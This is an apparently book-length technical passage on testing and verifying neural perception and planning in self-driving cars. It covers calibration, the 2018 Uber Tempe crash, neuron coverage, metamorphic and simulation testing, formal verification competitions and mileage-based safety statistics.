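Some encouraging results come from recalibrating in the new conditions. Ries and colleagues trained a detector on BDD100K and tested it on CODA, a different driving dataset. Their ranges were guaranteed to fully contain at least 60% of boxes, and on CODA they contained 69% to 72%. However, they had used 80% of the CODA predictions for calibration, so the distribution shift affected the detector but not the calibration. The figures also exclude objects the detector missed.

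*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) applies the method to the future paths of road users. After recalibration on half of each scene's test data, average coverage in five pedestrian scenes absent from training was 90.9%, against a target of 90%. In a harder test, ranges calibrated on slow traffic covered 99.8% of paths in fast traffic. They were wider than necessary because the fast vehicles mostly drove straight and were easier to predict. Ranges calibrated on fast traffic and applied to slow traffic would be more likely to be too narrow.

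Taylor and colleagues applied a related method, *conformal risk control*, to missed objects. It sets the detector's confidence threshold as high as possible while keeping the average miss rate within a chosen budget. If R is the average miss rate on n calibration images, the threshold must satisfy

(n / (n + 1)) R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the limited sample. With 99 images and a budget of 20%, R must be no more than about 19.2%.

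Taylor and colleagues calibrated the threshold of a fixed YOLO detector on clear-day images from BDD100K, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36%. Separate thresholds for night-time conditions brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. In a smaller collection of bad-weather images, a single threshold for all conditions led to a miss rate of 25% in fog. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept the miss rate just below 20% in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

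Even a 20% miss rate would be far too high for a car that relied on single images, and keeping misses to that rate at night produced more false alarms than any planner could act on directly. Calibration could adjust the balance between misses and false alarms, but it could not make the detector better at telling objects from background in the dark. The car would also have to know which threshold to use, and when the researchers tried to estimate the weather from camera images, they did not reliably identify fog.

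### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the driving system did in that time.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
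| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
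| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions. It could not calculate her direction without them, so it usually treated her as stationary. If a classification lasted long enough for the software to record a new series of positions, it assumed she was travelling along her lane, as a car or cyclist normally would. The software did not predict in either case that she would walk into the car's path.

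The software also did not explicitly account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard and the operator take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

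Removing the delay alone would have made only a modest difference, because the design also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at once within this limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the looser limit Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

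The human safeguards failed too. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber, which had cut the operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier and rarely reviewed the video of them. The company had no corporate safety plan, and the NTSB judged its safety culture inadequate. The NTSB also noted that the pedestrian had crossed at night in front of an approaching car, and that drugs may have impaired her judgement.

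Of the technical failures, only the unstable classification is likely to have come from a learned component. The NTSB does not describe how Uber built its classifier, but developers normally use trained networks for this task, and a person pushing a bicycle combines features of two categories. The other failures were design decisions to discard an object's history when its label changed, not to assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing, and to delay braking. Engineers could have written requirements against all of these and tested them with made-up object tracks, without camera images. They had reason to do so, because Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had reported people crossing in the middle of the road.

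Better calibration would have helped only if the rest of the software had used it. The changing labels already indicated uncertainty, but the path prediction treated each one as correct. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allow for crossings anywhere and brake without delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. That version also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from the new rules rather than better recognition.

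## Testing without a known right answer

Engineers could have tested Uber's path prediction with made-up object tracks because they could have specified where each pedestrian was going. Testers of a camera-based component seldom know the right answer in advance. They can run the test easily, but checking the output is slow, expensive or impossible. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*.

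For perception, the main obstacle is the time it takes to label images. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If a person needs one minute to mark every road user in an image, labelling that hour of driving takes 600 hours.

More labour does not solve the problem for planning. A car behind a slow cyclist can wait or overtake, and both may be safe. Even on an empty road, an image usually has no single correct steering angle because small variations are safe, as Tian, Jana and colleagues point out in *DeepTest* (2017). A recording of a human driver gives only one of many acceptable answers. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) describes the same problem for assistants built into clinical research software.

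### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Testers of conventional software can at least measure how much of the program their tests have run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because almost any image runs nearly all the code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input ran every line of code in most of the networks they tested.

They proposed *neuron coverage* as a replacement. A neuron is a small unit of the network that combines numbers from earlier units and passes on a result. It counts as activated if the result exceeds a threshold t. For a set of tests T and a set of neurons N,

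NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output rises above a set threshold during testing. If five of eight neurons do, coverage is 62.5%. With a threshold of 0.75, ten random images covered 100% of the code of three driving networks but only 2.5% to 3.9% of their neurons.

The DeepXplore tool uses this measure while looking for errors. It starts with an image that several networks classify alike, then changes the image in small steps to increase

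Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence in the original answer c, j is the network that the tool tries to make disagree with the others, and f_n is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims. The calculation resembles training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the image changes.

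The test compares the networks with each other instead of with a known right answer. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the image. Starting from 2,000 images, Pei and colleagues found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each driving network. In one case, darkening the picture slightly made a network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left. However, the method cannot reveal a mistake that all the networks share, and these three had learned from the same data.

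Adding the coverage term made the test images more varied, as measured by how much their pixels differed from the originals. In one experiment with handwritten digits, this difference rose from 237.9 to 283.3, although the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues considered this worthwhile, since many disagreements can have the same cause.

Other researchers soon doubted that coverage explained why such tools found errors. Many of the tools produce *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the tools probably found errors because they deliberately searched for such inputs, rather than because of high coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) supported these doubts.

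Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran the most extensive test of neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which steer a car. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the number of defects found, while 33 showed a negative one. Test suites with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that tests designed to raise coverage exposed fewer defects than a direct search for errors.

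Researchers responded with more elaborate measures, such as *NPC* (2022), which follows paths of neurons through the network instead of counting neurons separately. With 500 tests, its coverage was higher when the network's outputs were more varied, but with 100 tests the correlation was sometimes negative. Varied outputs are useful in a test suite, but producing them is not the same as detecting faults.

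Neural Coverage, a measure introduced in 2023, is based on the spread of neurons' outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, show that adding tests can lower it. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the suite still contains the original tests. The measure's designers had avoided such decreases by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

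Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage measures by how well they detect adversarial examples, as most studies have done. A test suite of such inputs may find many errors while leaving ordinary driving untested. The same objection applies to the studies that found neuron coverage to be a poor guide to adversarial weaknesses. There is little evidence about whether it helps to find ordinary errors, such as failing to detect a child in good light. Engineers therefore have no established percentage to replace the statement coverage they report for conventional software.

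### Metamorphic testing

When the correct output is unknown, *metamorphic testing* checks whether a program's outputs relate to one another as they should. A tester who does not know the sine of 37 degrees can still check that the program's results for 37 and −37 degrees differ only in sign.

For a network f that steers from camera images, a suitable relation is that adding rain to an image x should not change the steering angle by more than a tolerance ε:

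|f(rain(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε

With a tolerance of 10 degrees, four invented cases show what this check can and cannot detect.

| Situation | Angle on clear image | Angle on rainy image | Difference | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gentle left bend | 3° left | 5° left | 2° | Correct pass |
| Gentle left bend | 3° left | 9° right | 12° | Real error found |
| Sharp left bend, which needs 20° | 2° left | 1° left | 1° | Error missed, because both answers are wrong |
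| Artificial rain hides the road completely | 4° left | 16° left | 12° | False alarm, because no driver could steer from this image |

Tian and colleagues applied the idea to three networks that had done well in a steering contest run by Udacity, an online education company. They changed the brightness, blurred and rotated the images, and added artificial fog and rain. Requiring the same angle before and after the change would have raised many false alarms. They therefore measured each answer against the human driver's angle and allowed for the errors that the network already made on unaltered images:

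(θ_human − θ_altered)² ≤ λ × MSE

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and λ sets the tolerance. Testers can then use one human label for any number of altered versions of an image.

DeepTest reported 6,339 errors with the tolerance λ set to 5, but the total depends heavily on that setting. In rain, the three networks made 6,133 errors with λ = 1, 741 with λ = 5 and 63 with λ = 10. The total is also a poor measure of the number of separate faults, because 4,112 of the 6,339 errors came from a single network in fog.

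Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by eye and judged only 130, about 2%, to be false alarms. But their tolerance was generous: the error of 0.06 they give for one network, taken at face value, allows it to be wrong by about 14 degrees, when the wheels turn by at most 25 degrees. A tighter tolerance would have caught more of the dangerous errors but also raised more false alarms.

Unrealistic altered images also cause false alarms. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) complained that DeepTest's rain consisted of lines drawn over a dry scene, so nobody could tell whether the network or the test was at fault. They trained a generative network on YouTube footage of heavy snow and hard rain and used it to add that weather to sunny frames. They then counted the frames where the steering angle differed from the original frame's by more than a set limit.

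| Network | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 11,635 | 10,239 |
| Chauffeur | 710 | 71 | 4,839 | 653 |
| Rwightman | 656 | 0 | 334 | 14 |

Autumn's results in rain are suspicious. Exactly as many frames exceed 40 degrees as exceed 10, which suggests one breakdown rather than thousands of separate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn is unstable because it doesn't use earlier frames the way Chauffeur does. The test may also be responsible, because Autumn steers by the apparent motion in the images and DeepRoad repaints each frame separately. The artificial weather may therefore flicker from frame to frame in a way that real weather does not.

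### Test scenes from generative models

Newer generative models produce more convincing scenes and let testers use relations in which the car's behaviour *should* change. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to derive such relations from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. For example, it turns the rule about stopping at a red light into the relation that a car approaching an intersection should slow down if a red light is added to the scene.

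Three language models each propose a relation, and a checking step selects the most consistent one. Another model finds a recorded scene where the relation applies, because a rule about school zones, for example, can't be tested on a motorway. An image model then adds the object, and a video model turns the edited picture into a short clip, so each frame doesn't have to be edited separately. Liang and colleagues report up to 20.55% more violations than with existing methods. Each violation still needs interpretation, because a traffic light added at the roadside might appear to apply to another lane.

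*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) first has one model describe an image in words. A language model then changes details that should not affect the right answer, turning "a gray car driving down a foggy street" into a red car on a snowy one. Finally, an image generator draws the new scene, keeping the outlines of the original so that the old labels still apply.

Human reviewers judged that more than 99.7% of the images generated from a collection of everyday photographs still matched their labels. Even a few bad images can distort the test results, because they are the ones most likely to confuse a classifier. If a classifier got 100 of 10,000 generated images wrong, nearly 30 of those failures could come from faulty images rather than the classifier.

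### Searching for failures in simulation

An altered image tests the system's response at a single moment, but on the road a small steering error changes what the camera records next, and other road users react to the car. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) recommended testing whole systems in simulation.

Suppose engineers want to test a car's response to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

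1. They describe the scenario: a straight street, a van, a pedestrian and a car travelling at 50 km/h.
2. They choose the parameters to vary and their ranges. Here the only parameter is the car's distance from the pedestrian when she appears, from 10 to 100 metres.
3. They set a pass criterion. The simplest is that the car must not hit her. A stricter one is that the time to collision must never fall below, say, one second.
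4. A program runs the scenario, records the result and uses it to choose the next distance.

If the car starts to brake after half a second and slows at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 19 metres to stop. A search that repeatedly halves the interval would try distances of about 55, 32.5, 21.3, 15.6 and 18.4 metres. These five runs would locate the boundary between collisions and safe stops to within three metres.

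This search works because the failures form one block. If the car can stop at 30 metres, it can stop at 60. Learned perception can break this pattern, since the detector might find the pedestrian at 30 and 60 metres but miss her at 45, where her coat blends into a hedge. With ten parameters instead of one, trying ten values of each would take ten billion runs. Search programs therefore use a graded measure, such as the lowest time to collision in each run, to move towards more dangerous cases. They can still miss an isolated failure surrounded by safe results.

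Choosing a pass criterion raises the oracle problem again. Even with no delay, the car in this example needs 12 metres to stop, so a collision at 10 metres does not show that its software is faulty. Time to collision also misses some danger, because a car can pass 20 centimetres from a pedestrian at full speed without ever being on a collision course with her. Engineers also need a criterion for progress, because a car that never moves would pass most collision tests.

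### Estimating how often failures happen

A search can show that the car sometimes crashes, but it cannot give the crash rate, because it seeks out dangerous conditions. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and give each result less weight in proportion:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability of its conditions on real roads, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the simulation.

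Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one drive in 10,000, the car hits one in ten of these pedestrians, and it never crashes otherwise. The true rate is then one crash in 100,000 drives. Ordinary simulation would need about ten million drives to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10%. If engineers instead make a pedestrian step out in half the simulated drives, they weight each of those drives by 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for the change. In 2,000 drives they would expect 100 crashes, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or one in 100,000. This estimate is about as precise as the ordinary one but needs only one five-thousandth of the drives.

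The method depends on the engineers having identified the dangerous conditions. If the car also crashed once in the 1,000 drives without a pedestrian stepping out, that crash would have a weight of about 2 and make the estimate a hundred times larger. If the sample happened to include no such crash, the engineers would have no warning. The estimate also depends on p. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the engineers believe, the real crash rate is ten times the estimate.

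Traffic is harder than this example because a crash can result from a long series of actions by many road users. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the simulated vehicles around the car to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and which one. Most moments in traffic don't affect safety, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then weighted the results to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic.

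Their method tested how a car responds to other drivers 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. They also used it with a real automated car on test tracks, surrounding the car with simulated vehicles. Because those vehicles existed only in software, such a test gives little evidence about whether the car's cameras would detect real ones.

### From the simulator to the road

A simulator can mislead testers by leaving out the thing that goes wrong. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, for example, assumed ideal sensors. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2022) measured the difference between simulated and physical testing, using a small car and a detailed virtual copy of it. Some results carried over, but important differences remained. A model car on an indoor track cannot show how large those differences would be for a full-sized car in traffic, where there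 is far more to simulate.

Simulated tests can also give different results when engineers repeat them. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024) examined five test setups in two widely used open-source simulators. They found that this was common and could significantly change the results of automated searches for failures. A search might focus on a failure that will not recur, or discard a dangerous scenario because the car happened to pass.

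Repeating each scenario helps, but it means engineers can test fewer scenarios. If a car fails a scenario on 10% of runs, a single run will probably miss the problem, ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing it, and 29 runs are needed for a 95% chance. Engineers then have to find out whether the variation comes from the simulator or the car. If it comes from the simulator, they need to improve the simulator, but a car that sometimes brakes too late because its computer is busy has a real defect.

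### What a passed test suite supports

Passing a test suite shows that one version of the software met stated criteria on the inputs tested. Any broader claim depends on how the engineer chose those inputs. If a car passes 3,000 independent scenarios drawn at random from a defined range of conditions, the engineer can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios drawn in the same way. This calculation does not hold if the scenarios were picked by hand or if the team had already used them to correct the car.

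The pass criterion also limits what engineers can claim from a test. A metamorphic test in rain can show that the steering stayed consistent, but not that it was correct. Engineers can extend a simulated result to the road only where physical tests have shown that the simulator is accurate enough. They need a mathematical proof to claim that a component is right for *every* input in some range, and records of real driving to establish how often a car crashes in real traffic.

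## Proving properties of a neural network

A mathematical proof about a neural network needs a specification, which consists of a condition on the input and a condition on the output. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines verification as determining whether the output condition holds for every input that meets the input condition.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

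Research on proving properties of neural networks has concentrated on adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that networks get wrong. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to them in 2013. Changes too small for a person to see could make even the most accurate networks fail. An image altered to mislead one network often misleads others, which Kuwajima and colleagues consider a threat to automated driving.

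*Local robustness* means that no adversarial example exists close to a particular input. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

Here xᵢ is one of the numbers that make up the input, such as the amount of red in one pixel. If ε is one brightness level, each number can go up by one, down by one or stay the same. A colour image of only 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 numbers, so it has 3^8112 possible versions, a figure with 3,871 digits. Nobody can test them one at a time, so a proof has to cover them all at once.

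### Exact search

Many networks consist of weighted sums and an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If engineers knew which ReLUs had positive inputs, they could treat the network as a set of linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of positive and negative inputs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

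In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to skip most of these combinations. Their program searches for an input that violates the property. It starts with trial values for the whole network, even if some of them break the ReLU rule, and repairs these one by one. If it has to keep repairing the same ReLU, it splits the problem into two cases, one where that ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists and the property holds.

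Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest, but the search was still slow. Katz and colleagues tried it on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Proving one property for 41 of them took about 110 hours in total, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

### Bounds and branching

The best current tools calculate bounds on the output instead, and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. The simplest method is *interval propagation*, which passes a lowest and a highest value through each step of the network. Take the tiny network

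y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x)

for x between 0.9 and 1.1, and suppose engineers want to prove that y is below 0.2.

1. The first term, 2x − 1, lies between 0.8 and 1.2. It is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged.
2. The second term, x, lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and ReLU leaves it unchanged too.
3. The difference is therefore at least 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3 and at most 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

In fact, y = (2x − 1) − x = x − 1, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the property is true, but the bounds do not prove it. They are too wide because the highest value uses x = 1.1 in the first term and x = 0.9 in the second, and x cannot be both at once. Splitting the range of x into smaller intervals reduces this error.

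| Range of x | Calculated bounds on y | Enough to prove y < 0.2? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.3 to 0.3 | No |
| 0.9 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.1 | Yes |
| 1 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 0.2 | No, because y might equal 0.2 |
| 1 to 1.05 | −0.05 to 0.1 | Yes |
| 1.05 to 1.1 | 0 to 0.15 | Yes |

Two splits are enough here because the network has one input. Halving the range of each of five inputs would create 32 pieces, and doing the same for the small colour image would create 2^8112.

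Stronger tools pass on linear formulas as well as numbers. In the example, such a tool would work out that y = x − 1 and need no splits. It is less precise when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative. If z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, no straight line matches ReLU(z), so the tool encloses it between two lines, and the upper one is 0.1 too high at z = 0. Treating positive and negative z separately removes the error but doubles the number of cases. Twenty such ReLUs can produce about a million cases, and forty about a trillion. Larger networks usually have more of these ReLUs, and increasing ε also adds to their number. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect any exact method to take exponential time in the worst case.

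### The 2026 competition

Developers of these tools compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, on networks with between a few hundred and 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them within the time limits, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Its results varied widely between sets of problems.

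| Problem set | Numbers in each input | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance: rules about turns | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier: local robustness | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO detector: still finds the object | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers: local robustness | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable: local robustness | 3,072 or more | 27 | 11 | 22 |
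| Traffic-sign classifiers: local robustness | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The overall rate of 94% depends on which problems were included, so it is not the chance of proving any given property. Nearly a third of the problems concerned two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and without those problems the rate is 91%. The people who proposed the problems also selected them for difficulty, for example by removing vision transformer problems that a basic method could already solve.

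The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its verification problems are easier because they allow only one pixel to change. The calculations in the vision transformers are harder to enclose between straight lines, even though these networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters.

The traffic-sign results show that high test accuracy is little evidence of robustness. Two of the three networks classified more than 95% of German test signs correctly, yet α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for most of the problems and proved robustness for none. Developers can train networks so that robustness is easier to prove, but this lowers their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, one network trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels in 255 classified 84% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN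 proved it both correct and robust on 66%. For changes of 8 levels, a similar network classified 57% correctly and was proved both correct and robust on 35%.

The simplified YOLO detector is the closest of these to the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, the emergency braking system. But its images have 2,704 pixels, compared with SMIRK's 361,000, and its developers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. The property is also modest, requiring only that at least one box still identify the object after a small change to the image.

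The tools can make mistakes too. Eight of the 13, including the winner, had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect; the winner had only one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. ACT may be right, but few of these problems have known counterexamples, so the set would seldom expose a false proof. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that another program can check. Rounding is another weakness, because many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, while the car's computer rounds them.

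### Aircraft collision avoidance

The 45 networks that Katz and colleagues examined came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. The original design used a table of more than two gigabytes, which researchers compressed into networks of less than three megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then scores five options, which are carrying on and turning weakly or strongly to either side.

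Because each input has a physical meaning, engineers can write rules for the output. For example, if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise a strong right turn. Reluplex proved this rule and refuted another, which exposed a disagreement between the network and the original table. A third rule failed on 35 networks, but their behaviour was acceptable, so the mistake was in the rule. In 2017 Reluplex needed about 50 hours to prove one of the rules for a single network, and it ran out of time on some others. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 combinations of rule and network with a limit of 116 seconds each.

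Even so, these rules do not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because each covers a single piece of advice and a collision depends on a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft flying straight. Within a minute they found cases where the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the network turned it back. They could prove safety only for a version that rounds its inputs, and only under restricted conditions, for example when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second.

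### No formula for a pedestrian

A network that processes camera images takes pixel values as inputs, not quantities like distance or speed. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, and nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a formula over hundreds of thousands of pixels. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the same point about telling dogs from cats. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), specifying what such a network should do is often impractical, if not impossible, whereas local robustness is still well defined. Because complete specifications are so hard to write, developers of detectors set performance targets instead.

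Like a metamorphic test, local robustness compares the network's answers with each other, so a classifier can pass even if it mistakes a child for a signpost on every nearby image. Engineers can require the correct answer instead, but only for labelled images. A proof also covers only small changes to the pixels. When the child takes one step, the pixels along the edge of a dark coat may change by a hundred brightness levels, so a proof for one camera frame usually does not cover the next.

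### Semantic changes and generated images

Researchers have tried to make the input condition more meaningful. A *semantic perturbation* changes something about the scene or the camera, such as the viewing angle, instead of letting every pixel vary freely. One set of problems in the 2026 competition does this for indoor cameras, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties. But the camera movements are tiny. One is a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second. The problems also give each pixel a separate range, so they include images that no camera movement could produce. Some of the six counterexamples found may be such images.

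Changes in weather are harder to describe. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that simple equations often cannot express such changes, and proposes using a generative model as part of the specification. The model turns a few numbers into an image, and engineers prove a property for every image it can produce from a range of those numbers. This reduces the number of inputs to about as many as ACAS Xu has. One such property, in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), is that a steering network must always choose a right turn when the image indicates one.

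The competition included a test of this approach. A generator draws the view from a car, using the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools had to determine whether the estimate stayed close to the true distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. The pictures are at most 64 pixels wide, and four numbers cannot describe everything that might surround a vehicle on a real road.

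*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model. If the model never generates a person in a wheelchair, the proof does not cover that case. To find what the model omits, engineers have to compare its pictures with real ones, but their collection of real pictures may have the same gaps.

### Proofs for the planner

Engineers can also leave perception out of the proof and assume that its errors stay within bounds. Suppose a car needs about 19 metres to stop, like the one braking from 50 km/h in the simulation example. If perception always detects a stationary pedestrian ahead and reports the distance to within 2 metres, a planner that brakes when the reported distance falls to 22 metres will always stop in time, because the true distance is then at least 20 metres.

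This is a guarantee about the planner, and it also gives the perception team a required accuracy for the distance. It suits failures like those in the Tempe crash, where the software discarded an object's history and delayed braking. The collisions Bak and Tran found show that checking decisions is worthwhile even when the analysis assumes perfect sensors. But if the detector never reports a pedestrian, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Safety envelopes that override a dangerous plan while the car is driving have the same weakness if they rely on the same detector.

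*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that proofs of this kind cannot measure how safe the system is when perception violates the assumptions made about it. It instead assigns each possible error a probability in each situation and calculates the chance that the whole system fails. The calculation can be exact, but the probabilities must come from test data, which has the familiar problems of small groups and misses that repeat from frame to frame.

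## What miles driven can show about safety

Even when engineers cannot predict a car's behaviour from a specification, they can count how often it crashes. Engineers don't need to understand the network to do this, and the count covers the whole driving system, including faults nobody thought to test for. But serious crashes are rare, so cars must drive an enormous number of miles before the count is useful.

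### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If every mile is independent and carries the same risk p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%. The limit is the value at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

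p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if an event doesn't occur in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. So 3,000 random scenarios without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, the fleet would need about 435 million miles if there were one death and about 578 million if there were two. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could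 not demonstrate safety in this way before selling the cars to the public.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven almost exactly the distance in that first calculation. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Most of those miles were in commercial service, so the public was exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulated.

The mileage does not settle the question about deaths, because the 275 million miles figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must include this one.

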